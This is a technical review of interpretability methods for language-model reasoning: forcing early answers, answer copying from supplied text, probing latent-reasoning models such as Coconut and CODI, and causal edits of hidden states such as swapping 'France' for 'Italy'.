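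The tasks also differ. A model can often answer a question about a historical term from memory, but can rarely do so for a word problem that needs four calculations. Boppana and colleagues' results support this explanation, because they used the same method on the same models and found far more early answers on the recall questions than on the science questions. Guessing also gives a model a 25 per cent chance of being right on a multiple-choice question, while a guessed number is almost always wrong.

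Differences between models probably contribute to the gap. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and found that on MMLU-Redux, a probe could generally read the final answer earlier in larger models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B models were much alike. Garcia's models are small and were not trained for long reasoning. Differences in task and definition seem enough to explain most of the gap, but no study has run the same models on both kinds of question and applied all the definitions.

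### What the request adds

Asking for an answer changes what the model does. Scalena and colleagues call their request a "soft intervention" because it pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning. Boppana and colleagues chose the wording that most often made the model answer with a letter immediately. Choosing wording this way makes the data easier to collect, but it favors requests that make the model less likely to express doubt.

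The smaller models in their study show that forcing an answer can make it less accurate. In the 14B and 32B models, forced answers were about as accurate as the probe in the first half of the reasoning but got worse in the second half, while the probe did not. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted late may rely too heavily on whatever it is working on at that moment. Ending the reasoning abruptly also produces text that the model would rarely write itself. In either case, a change in the forced answer need not mean that the model had switched answers internally.

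The model also keeps computing while it reads the request and answers, so it can combine earlier results or do another step of arithmetic. If the reasoning stops at "48 in April and 24 in May", a forced answer of 72 does not show that the model had added the numbers before the request. The model can do even more computation if it is allowed to write a longer answer. In the study by Scalena and colleagues, Gemma sometimes wrote a whole calculation as its answer, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

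Some forced answers match the final answer by luck, and the first-hit rule makes this problem worse because it gives the model many attempts. A model that guessed at random among four options at every cut would first match its final answer at the fourth cut, on average. In a chain of 40 steps, the rule would place about 36 steps after the commitment. Real forced answers at neighbouring steps tend to agree, so the effect will usually be smaller. The stable rule is much safer, since five random guesses in a row would all match only about one time in a thousand.

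Even a correct and confident forced answer may be one the model could give but has not adopted. On a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, Boppana and colleagues' probe became 90 per cent confident in an option that follows the older Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model began to consider the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90 per cent confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

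Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch with a question that models tend to get wrong. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. For 22 of these runs, Jo took hidden states from just before the recommendation and read them with a decoder trained to answer questions about such states. The decoder gave "walk" for 15 of the 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text.

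The decoder also gave "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. The model may have leaned towards walking and changed its answer late, or the decoder may have been wrong. Six runs are too few to tell which, and the decoder's answers depended on how the question was worded. In 16 runs that ended in "walk", the decoder received the states of the recommendation itself. It identified the answer 11 times when asked to choose between walking and driving, but only twice when asked what answer the model was going to give.

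### Copying an answer from the supplied text

A forced answer may also come straight from the words before the request. Two of the 2026 studies tested this by giving models finished reasoning and changing parts of it. Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia separately varied whether this line was correct and whether the steps before it were correct. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B then gave the correct answer.

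| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

A correct last line almost completely made up for wrong reasoning, but a wrong last line often led to a wrong answer even when the reasoning was correct. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when it came last and 2 per cent of the time when Garcia put it in a heading before the question. The 3B model also followed a wrong last line 69 per cent of the time when it had written the reasoning itself.

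This makes it risky to infer from such tests which steps matter. Earlier studies often introduced errors into different parts of the reasoning and treated the part where errors lowered accuracy the most as the most important. In the 3B model, errors in the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that third contained the answer line. The drop was only 4 points after Garcia removed that line, so the original result mostly showed where the answer was written.

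Larger models seem less likely to follow a wrong last line. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it 59 per cent of the time, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, 30 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 32B 1 per cent. Garcia also reports 100 per cent for the 7B model, but that test used a more strongly worded line, so the figure should not be compared directly with the 32B result.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found that smaller models, with one to two billion parameters, often answer by copying the last number in the reasoning. Liu took each model's own correct reasoning on GSM8K problems, changed some of the numbers, and added a marker that calls for the answer. When every number except the correct answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B still answered correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. When the correct answer was replaced as well, their accuracy fell to 8 and 12 per cent. When a wrong number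 was added after the correct answer, they gave the wrong number 87 to 95 per cent of the time. Gemma-2-2B did so only 12 to 19 per cent of the time, in the subset of problems where the method worked reliably for it.

Qwen copied a wrong number 89 per cent of the time when the number followed "the answer is", 45 per cent when the number stood alone and 21 per cent when it followed "Note". The model is therefore responding to text that presents a number as the answer, not simply repeating the most recent number.

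Copying can also hide what a model can work out. When Liu cut the reasoning before the correct answer first appeared, Qwen answered correctly 39.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 7.6 per cent when the steps were intact but a wrong number replaced the answer, and 10.6 per cent with no reasoning at all. About three quarters of the problems that the models could solve from the cut-off text needed only one more operation. This is direct evidence that a model can finish a calculation after the researcher asks for the answer.

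Liu also points out that when the models reasoned freely, their answer matched the last number in their reasoning 96 to 97 per cent of the time, and at least 90 per cent of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a model that made a mistake in its reasoning and reported the resulting wrong total would show the same match.

Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, with apparently opposite results. The model copied the added wrong number only 9.5 per cent of the time in Liu's test, but followed the wrong answer line far more often in Garcia's. One likely reason is that Liu left the correct answer in the text and added a wrong number after it, whereas Garcia replaced the correct answer line. A model may reject a wrong number when the text also contains the correct answer, but accept it when the correct answer is missing.

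If the text has already stated the final answer, a forced answer that matches it may show only that the model can read it there. If the text has just calculated a subtotal, the model may give that instead, and a researcher could mistake it for an answer the model was considering. In gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues found that separate attempts at the same problem tended to share the same confident wrong answers, at similar points in the reasoning. They interpret these as hypotheses that the model later revised. Copied subtotals would produce the same pattern, because different attempts at a problem often calculate the same intermediate values in the same order.

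Conversely, Garcia's low figure after the first step could understate what the models were able to work out by then, if they copied the first subtotal instead of continuing the calculation. A simple check is to record how often the forced answer equals the last number or option in the supplied text. A stronger check is to change that number and see whether the forced answer changes with it.

### Reasoning cut off by accident

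A limit on output length can also interrupt a model's reasoning, but without a request for an answer. Such a limit nearly reversed one of Jo's conclusions. The first full run of the car-wash experiment capped each output at 1,024 tokens. With written reasoning, the model recommended walking in 45 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on its instructions, which suggested that reasoning reduced the error.

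Jo then read the 35 outputs that included reasoning but no recommendation and found that 31 had reached the limit before the model finished reasoning. The scoring had counted them as runs without a wrong answer. If 9 of 20 runs are cut off and the other 11 are all wrong, the error rate is 55 per cent across all runs but 100 per cent among those that gave an answer. Jo repeated all the runs with reasoning at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none reached it. The model now recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of runs, the same range as without reasoning.

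## Scoring supplied answers at each step of hidden reasoning

A model that reasons in hidden vectors writes no text for a researcher to cut short. The researcher can still end the hidden steps early, supply a candidate answer by teacher forcing and record how probable the model makes it. If the candidate consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, its log-probability after hidden step $t$ is

$$\log P_t(a)=\sum_{u=1}^{L}\log p\big(a_u\mid x,\;h_{1:t},\;S,\;a_{<u}\big)$$

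Here $x$ is the question, $h_{1:t}$ are the hidden states so far, and $S$ is a template such as "The answer is". The researcher supplies the answer's earlier tokens, $a_{<u}$.

Suppose the three tokens of an answer get probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.98. Their product, the joint probability, is about 0.019, so the model would write this answer roughly once in 54 attempts. Researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which turns the product into a geometric mean:

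$$(0.02\times0.95\times0.98)^{1/3}\approx0.27$$

The mean is 14 times larger because the last two tokens are easy to predict once the researcher has supplied the first. If the three tokens spell one long word, the scores of the last two may reflect only its spelling.

The two scores can rank two answers in opposite orders. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.05 has a higher joint probability than the three-token answer, but its geometric mean is less than a fifth as large. The joint probability measures how often the model would write exactly this string. It puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token can lower it but never raise it. The geometric mean removes that disadvantage but favours answers with predictable endings.

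The scores also depend on the template. After "The answer is", a model might continue with "probably" or "that", which lowers every candidate's probability. A template can also favour one candidate regardless of the question, which a researcher can check by scoring the same candidates after unrelated questions. The method compares only the strings on the researcher's list. If the model would write "true" but the list contains only "Yes" and "No", the scores are for words the model would not have used, and rescaling them to add up to one hides this.

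Researchers accept these problems because the scores contain no sampling noise and always refer to the same text. If changing a hidden state lowers an answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.25, teacher forcing measures the difference in two runs. Sampling would require more than 600 answers per condition for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

### How Coconut and CODI reason

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds each final hidden state back into the model as the next input. One marker opens this hidden phase, and another closes it after a fixed number of steps.

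Training begins with written reasoning and removes it in stages. At stage $k$, hidden steps replace the first $k$ written steps. Each written step is replaced by one hidden step in logic puzzles and by two in arithmetic. The training loss counts only the remaining text, so it rewards hidden states for helping the model predict that text, not for resembling the sentences they replaced.

CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks at once. In one, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. In the other, it runs six hidden steps before answering. Training pulls the second task's hidden states towards those of the first at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", in every layer. A small network transforms each hidden state before the model takes it back in.

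Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training text because the model could copy the answer from it. When they included it, the accuracy of their GPT-2 model on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 31.7 per cent. Omitting the step affects what a readout can find. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, trained a CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it problems with three steps. The logit lens showed the first intermediate value at the third hidden vector and the second at the fifth, but did not show the final answer at any hidden vector. In such a model, the score of the final answer after step five depends on a calculation that the model still has to do after the hidden steps end.

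### Zeroing steps and stopping early

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published a step-by-step study of both methods. They used pretrained GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as backbones and gave each version six hidden steps. They tested the models on 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA.

The first test replaced one hidden state with zeros, let the later steps run as usual and measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changed. On GSM8K, several models reached flip rates of 10 to 20 per cent or more, while on CommonsenseQA the rates mostly stayed below 10 per cent. In several cases, zeroing a middle step changed the most answers. Coconut generally had higher flip rates than CODI on the same backbone, and stronger backbones had lower flip rates.

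*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, by Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), suggests why the two methods differ. They found that CODI's hidden states settle towards a stable pattern, whereas Coconut's spread apart, so a disturbance to one Coconut step could grow over later steps.

Li and colleagues conclude that arithmetic depends more on the hidden steps than commonsense questions do, but the flip rate alone doesn't establish this. A disturbed model can give any number as the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a commonsense question has only five options, so the model may return to its original choice by chance. The rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Coconut with GPT-2 gets only about a third of GSM8K problems right, and a wrong answer that the model barely preferred may flip easily. Counting flips separately for right and wrong answers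 would show how much this affects the rate.

Zeroing may also create states that never occur in normal use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, in which case a changed answer may show only that the unusual input disrupted the model. They tried five alternatives on one CODI model, including average states and added noise, and the same steps stood out. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to zeros, but no question produces the average state over all questions either.

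Cywinski and colleagues used more natural replacements. They overwrote a hidden vector with an average from other problems with either the same intermediate values or different ones. Accuracy fell only when the values differed, and only at the third and fifth positions, where the lens had shown the intermediate results. This is better evidence than a flip rate because it shows what the two vectors contribute, not just that the model relies on having something there. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a matching result for CODI on other short problems, where restoring the original hidden steps after corrupting the input recovered much of the lost accuracy.

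In their second test, Li and colleagues stopped the hidden reasoning after step $k$ and let the model answer. If $k_i$ is the first step at which the model answers question $i$ correctly, the share of questions solved by step $k$ is

$$S(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{k_i\le k\}$$

On CommonsenseQA this share rose quickly over the first few steps and then flattened, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until step six.

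The curve counts a question as solved once the model first answers it correctly, whatever it answers later, so the curve cannot fall. A model that guessed at random among five options at each step would appear to have solved 20 per cent of questions by step one, 49 per cent by step three and 74 per cent by step six. Its curve would also rise quickly and then begin to flatten. Luck should add less than this in practice, but plotting the accuracy at each step separately would avoid the problem. Lucky guesses affect the GSM8K curves less, since a guessed number is rarely right.

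*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) avoids the problem by also recording the step after which the answer stops changing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, these models rarely needed any hidden steps to reach a stable answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their steps.

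They then trained models that could each answer directly, after hidden steps or after written steps, so all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, direct answers and hidden reasoning were within 0.4 percentage points of each other in accuracy. On arithmetic, hidden reasoning was 5.9 points better than direct answering in one of the four models and within 2.4 points of it in the other three. Cywinski and colleagues, who devised this comparison, found that hidden reasoning had a 4.9-point advantage on GSM8K. The hidden steps seem to help somewhat with arithmetic, but much of the benefit credited to them comes from training on worked solutions.

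### Tracing influence from step to step

Li and colleagues also used teacher forcing to trace how one step affects the answer at later ones. They zeroed step $t$, stopped after a later step $s$, and compared the probabilities for each token of the correct answer with those from a normal run:

$$W_{t,s}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1L\sum_{u=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}}(\cdot\mid a_{<u})\,\Big\|\,p^{(s)}_{\text{zeroed }t}(\cdot\mid a_{<u})\Big)\right]$$

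For comparison, they divided written reasoning into at most six steps and applied the same procedure to the last-layer state at the end of each. On GSM8K, at least 60 per cent of the total influence in written reasoning was between neighbouring steps, compared with the 33 per cent expected if all 15 pairs of steps had equal influence. The hidden-reasoning models had much more influence between steps further apart. In Coconut, early steps often had the strongest effect on the answer at the final step, while CODI varied more between backbones.

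Part of this contrast between the two sets of graphs may come from the intervention, because a token's last-layer state can affect later steps in more ways in Coconut and CODI than in written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, later positions can't attend to that state, so in written reasoning it can affect them only through the next token. In Coconut and CODI, the state becomes the next input, and every later position can attend to what the layers compute from it.

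The long-distance links also have a simpler explanation than a signal that jumps over intermediate steps. When the model scores the answer after step six, the answer's tokens can normally attend directly to step one. A large $W_{1,6}$ may then mean that the answer depends on step one, even if step six contains no information from step one. To show that step one changed step six, researchers would have to compare the hidden states at step six.

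Averaging over tokens can also hide effects. If zeroing a step changes the first token of a long number but not the tokens that follow, the overall change looks small when the right first token is supplied.

### Two readouts that disagree

The third part of the study asks when the model settles on an answer. Li and colleagues ran each yes-or-no question from StrategyQA, a set with 229 test questions, several times with random sampling, and kept the questions that produced both answers. They then estimated the support for "Yes" and "No" after each hidden step and computed a superposition score:

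$$SS(t)=\min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\,p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally probable, 0.05 when their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and zero when one answer has a probability of 1.

With teacher forcing, the score was low at every step, which suggests that the model committed early. With a probe, the score was much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two methods to mean that the output leans towards one answer early, while the hidden states keep both answers available until late. CODI models scored higher than Coconut models on the probe.

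A probe that has learned nothing would also produce a high score. Li and colleagues describe balancing the probe's training data between the two answers, so an uninformed probe would give each about 0.5. For a calibrated probe, the link between ignorance and the score is exact. Calibrated means that of all the cases where the probe gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right in 70 per cent. Its chance of being wrong is then always the smaller of the two probabilities, so

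$$\mathbb E[SS(t)]=P(\text{the probe's favoured answer is wrong at step }t)$$

An average score of 0.4 would mean only that the probe is right 60 per cent of the time. The late drop would mean the probe becomes more accurate at the last step. That could happen even if the model's answer was already fixed at step one, in a form that a linear probe can't read.

As with any probabilities rescaled over two options, an even split also can't distinguish strong support for both answers from no support for either.

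It is also unclear which probe produced the curves. The main text describes a fixed procedure that puts the hidden state into a hand-written context and takes the model's next-token probabilities. The appendix describes a separate logistic regression for each step, trained to predict the run's final answer. With the fixed procedure, an even split could come from a context in which the model was unlikely to output either word. The regressions could also give an even split if they had too little training data, since a GPT-2 state has 768 dimensions and fewer than 229 test questions would have passed the filter.

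The repeated runs also pose a problem. The sampling settings that Li and colleagues list control how a model picks tokens, but neither method picks tokens during the hidden steps, and Shen and colleagues describe CODI as fully deterministic. Unless something else added noise, every run of a question went through identical hidden states, even when the runs ended in different answers. A probe could then learn at best which questions usually end in "Yes", and couldn't predict which answer a particular run would give.

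If the hidden states were identical, the low teacher-forced scores are odd, because the probabilities of the two answers after the last step should roughly match how often sampling produced each one. A question answered "yes" in twelve runs and "no" in eight should have a superposition score near 0.4. The kept questions may have had only one unusual answer among many runs, or the sampling may have been more random than the model's own probabilities. The scored words could also be the wrong ones, because the paper's example of StrategyQA training data ends in "true", while the paper describes both readouts as comparing "Yes" with "No".

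Li and colleagues used different answer templates for the two models, "The answer is" for CODI and three hash signs for Coconut, because each model had learned to answer in that format. A difference between their teacher-forced scores could therefore come from the template rather than the method. Scoring each model with both templates would show how much the template matters.

The most useful addition would be the probe's accuracy and calibration at each step, on questions it was not trained on. If accuracy stays near 50 per cent until the last step, the high scores show only that the probe could not read the outcome earlier. If accuracy is already high at step two while the score remains near 0.5, the probe is underconfident. Neither result would show that the state holds both answers. To show that, researchers would need to measure support for "Yes" and "No" separately and find both well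 above their levels on unrelated questions.

### Does a hidden state contain several lines of reasoning?

The idea that hidden reasoning keeps several options open comes from Hao and colleagues' work on ProsQA. Its puzzles give statements about invented categories, such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and ask which of two categories someone belongs to. A solver has to find a path through the statements from the person to one of the two categories, past many dead ends. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut searches these paths in parallel. A hidden state would then be a superposition, representing several possible next steps at once.

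Hao and colleagues' main evidence is a score based on supplied tokens. They stopped Coconut after one or two hidden steps, had it continue in writing, and scored each category by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name. In one puzzle about Alex, "lempus" scored highest after one hidden step, at 0.33. After two steps, "rorpus", which is reached through a different category, "grimpus", scored 0.87. The researchers compare this to a breadth-first search, which looks at all the options at one level before going deeper.

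A probability of 0.33 for the leading option does not require a parallel search, because ordinary language models routinely spread their probability over several next words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also point out that the result depended on what the model was asked for. Hao and colleagues asked Coconut for the next reasoning step. If they had asked for the final answer, they would probably have found that Coconut had it before any hidden steps.

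Hao and colleagues' own comparisons support this objection. They trained versions of GPT-2 with the same staged removal of written steps, but either replaced the hidden states with a meaningless pause token or left them out.

| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, no hidden steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

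The staged training accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA. A model solves the task almost as well without hidden steps, so a parallel search across them can't be necessary. On arithmetic, the hidden states do seem to help.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the ProsQA experiment with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models. Removing all the hidden steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. They also applied the output step to each hidden state and rescaled the probabilities to cover only the puzzle's categories. The final answer dominated from the first step, whereas in a model that reasoned in writing, the correct next category ranked highest until the final answer overtook it at the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from step to step.

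In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) come to a similar view of Coconut using other tasks. Disturbing its hidden steps had little effect on the answers, and the models relied on accidental patterns in the datasets. This fits poorly with the higher flip rates Li and colleagues found on arithmetic, but the two studies used different tasks and disturbances.

### Mixing tokens without training

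A related method, soft thinking, needs no training. Instead of choosing one token, the model takes in an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde e=\sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

If "so" has a probability of 0.6 and "but" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "so" plus 0.4 times that of "but". In principle, the model could then follow both continuations.

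Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that a model given a mixture of possible next tokens follows only one of them. They collected nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B working on competition mathematics. For each step, they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The prediction after the mixture was usually almost identical to the one after the most likely token, and often about as different as possible from the one after the second most likely.

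However, most of these mixtures were already close to a single token before the model processed them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the average entropy of the mixture weights in the same model at 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens weighted at 95.5 and 4.5 per cent.

Wu and colleagues' second test is more informative. They selected steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, and set the tokens' weights in the mixture to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the mixture's top ten tokens with the top five for each token alone. The overlap with both tokens rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token kept rising until it was complete, while the overlap with the second declined.

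The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the initial rise is weak evidence that the model briefly considered both continuations. The result at the last layer is stronger, because there the lens gives the model's actual output. But it covers only one position, and later positions can attend to the mixed position's earlier layers, where some trace of the second token may remain. The test also can't show whether the model follows the larger weight or the token that fits the context better, because the more likely token always had the larger weight. Repeating the test with the weights swapped would show which one the model follows.

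Soft thinking also did worse on average than ordinary sampling in all three models that Wu and colleagues tested. With QwQ-32B, soft thinking averaged 80.1 per cent and ordinary sampling 82.4 per cent. But these models were not trained on mixed inputs, so their failure to use them is weak evidence about models that learn to reason in hidden vectors.

### Models trained from scratch

The best evidence for superposition comes from small models that learn hidden reasoning from the start. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows mathematically how a two-layer transformer could search a network of connected points in parallel by keeping all the points it has reached in one vector. When such a model was trained, its hidden state after $i$ steps was markedly more similar to the embeddings of points within $i$ links of the starting point than to those of more distant points, and most similar to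 those of the points the search had just reached. Uncertainty about the next word would not obviously produce this pattern, because the state also resembled points that the search had already passed.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of how training leads to this. In a simplified version of the model, the weight that controls how strongly it follows links from the current points stops growing during training, so the model never becomes selective enough to follow one link and drop the others.

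Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same kind of state in small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. The correct next category usually had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. Without hidden steps, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent in a two-layer model and from 91.2 to 34.1 per cent in a twelve-layer model. The twelve-layer model is the same size as the GPT-2 that did not use its hidden steps after fine-tuning, so size alone does not explain why pretrained models take the shortcut.

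The fall to 13.8 per cent probably exaggerates how much information the hidden steps carry. If the simplified puzzles also offer two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent, well above 13.8. The researchers had trained these models to name the first category on the path after one hidden step, the second after two, and so on, so a model with no hidden steps may be answering a different question. A more precise test would erase a single category from the hidden state and check whether the model fails only on paths that run through it.

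## Checking a readout by changing the hidden state

When a lens gives "France" at a middle layer, the model may be using France to work out its answer, or France may be readable there without being used. A researcher can test this by changing the part of the hidden state that reads as "France", letting the remaining layers run, and checking whether the answer changes as it would if the model were using France.

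### Three ways to change a state

If $\hat v$ is the direction that a lens assigns to a word at this layer, scaled to length one, ablating it leaves the state

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The dot product measures how much of that direction the state contains.

Patching replaces the whole state at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ with the state from the same place in a run on another prompt, $x^*$:

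$$h_i^\ell(x)\leftarrow h_i^\ell(x^*)$$

Copying in the hidden state from another run brings in everything the model had computed at that point in that run. If the answer changes, we therefore know that something in the state matters, but not which word.

A coordinate swap changes much less. The version in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the lens directions for the old and the new word, $v_s$ and $v_t$, side by side in a matrix and exchanges their coordinates:

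$$V=[v_s\;\;v_t],\qquad c=V^\dagger h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the two coordinates that best account for the state, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Multiplied out, the edit adds a multiple of the difference between the two directions:

$$h' = h+(c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s)$$

Suppose the direction for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "Italy" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (4.6, 0.8, 2). The state contains 4 units of France and 1 of Italy, plus a third component unrelated to either. Swapping the two amounts adds 3 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which gives (3.4, 3.2, 2), or 1 unit of France and 4 of Italy. The dot products of the original state with the two directions are 4.6 and 3.4, rather than 4 and 1, because the directions overlap and each product includes part of the other word.

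*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), an interactive tool for making such edits, uses a simpler swap. It removes the state's component along the old word's direction and adds $s$ times as much along the new word's direction, where $s$ is usually 2 or 4.

### A worked test: champagne, France and Paris

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The answer is "Paris", and "France" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

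The researcher first checks that the model answers "Paris" and records where the lens gives "France". The researcher should use other prompts to choose which layers to edit, because a layer can look best by chance on the prompts being tested. When Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on half of their examples and scored the other half, their success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.

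The researcher then swaps France for Italy. If later layers look up the capital of whatever country the state represents, the model should answer "Rome", a word that played no part in the edit. The change in the gap between the two answers' logits shows partial effects:

$$\Delta=(z'_{\text{Rome}}-z'_{\text{Paris}})-(z_{\text{Rome}}-z_{\text{Paris}})$$

Here $z'$ is a logit after the edit. If "Paris" led by 6 logits before the swap and leads by 1 afterwards, $\Delta$ is 5, even though the top word has not changed.

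The result means little without other edits for comparison:

| Edit | Expected answer if the model uses "France" | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap France for Italy | Rome | Whether the country determines the answer |
| Swap Paris for Rome | Rome, but starting at later layers | Whether the first swap only changed the answer directly |
| Random direction of equal size | Paris | Whether any disturbance would do |
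| Unrelated words, such as "violin" and "carpet" | Paris | Whether any lens direction would do |
| Swap France for Italy at other layers and positions | Paris, once later computation has read the country | Where the model uses the country |
| Copy the state from a prompt about prosecco | Rome | How much any edit at this place could achieve |

"Equal size" has to refer to the size of the change in the state. Swapping "violin" and "carpet" would barely change this state because it contains little of either, so the researcher has to scale up the swap to match.

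Changing the question gives another check. If the prompt asks for the language of the country that makes champagne, the same swap should produce "Italian". If it asks for the continent, the answer should remain "Europe".

Even "Rome" has a rival explanation, which Nanda describes. The model might never work out the country as a separate step. It might find in parallel that champagne is French and that the question wants a capital, and combine the two. Write $f$ and $i$ for "French" and "Italian", $n$ for "country" and $k$ for "capital", and suppose the directions are simple sums:

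$$v_{\text{France}}=f+n,\quad v_{\text{Paris}}=f+k,\quad v_{\text{Italy}}=i+n,\quad v_{\text{Rome}}=i+k$$

Then $v_{\text{Italy}}-v_{\text{France}}$ and $v_{\text{Rome}}-v_{\text{Paris}}$ both equal $i-f$. Swapping the countries is the same edit as swapping the capitals, apart from its size, so it would turn "Paris" into "Rome" even if the model never used a country to find a capital.

The two explanations predict different timing. If the model finds the country first, the country swap should work at earlier layers than the capital swap. If the two words only share a general association with France, both swaps should work at about the same layers.

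Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison using 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept in each for a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to the one implied by the new concept in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. They compared the timing only in successful trials.

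Nanda considers this good evidence against the Frenchness explanation. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better throughout. If Nanda is right that the replication's questions were too easy, this result is not evidence that the model skips the intermediate step, but it does not support the two-step explanation either.

### When the result follows from how the direction was chosen

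The Jacobian lens picks out directions by their average effect on later words. It is therefore partly circular to test a readout of "rugby" by adding the lens's "rugby" direction to the hidden state and checking whether the model says "rugby".

The logit lens has the same problem, but worse. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it questions whose answers were capitals, such as Paris, and pushed the state at the last token towards a different capital, such as Tokyo. With logit-lens directions, the new capital became the top prediction for at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7 of 34 onward. The model had no reason to represent Tokyo before the push, so changing its prediction to a word this way does not show that it had been using that word.

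The same concern applies to one of Gurnee and colleagues' main experiments. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the lens direction of its choice for that of an item outside its ten most likely answers. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

They then tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. For each concept, they took the average state after a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But with all edits scaled to the same size, swapping the lens part put the new item in the top five in 59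 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

The remainder might still work by causing later layers to write the concept back into the lens directions. To block this, the researchers clamped the relevant lens coordinates to their values from a normal run at every layer and position, and the 5 per cent fell to zero.

These numbers show that a small part of the state controls what the model names. The contrast between the parts is not surprising, because the lens part contains the directions that make the model say the word and the remainder lacks them. Clamping those directions blocks most ways of saying the word, so a fall to zero was also likely.

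A similar experiment with two-step questions avoids much of this problem, because the model had to answer with a different word from the one in the edit. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states from prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping the lens part of this average produced the new answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the plain lens directions (60 per cent). Swapping the rest of the average worked in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent with clamping. However, the clamp covered up to 25 words related to the concept. If "Paris" was among those for "France", the clamp would have blocked the answer as well as the intermediate step.

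Other edits had effects that are hard to explain if a direction only makes its own word more likely. When Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in its hidden state changed its answer from 8 to 6. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word, turning "the coming fight" into "the morning light".

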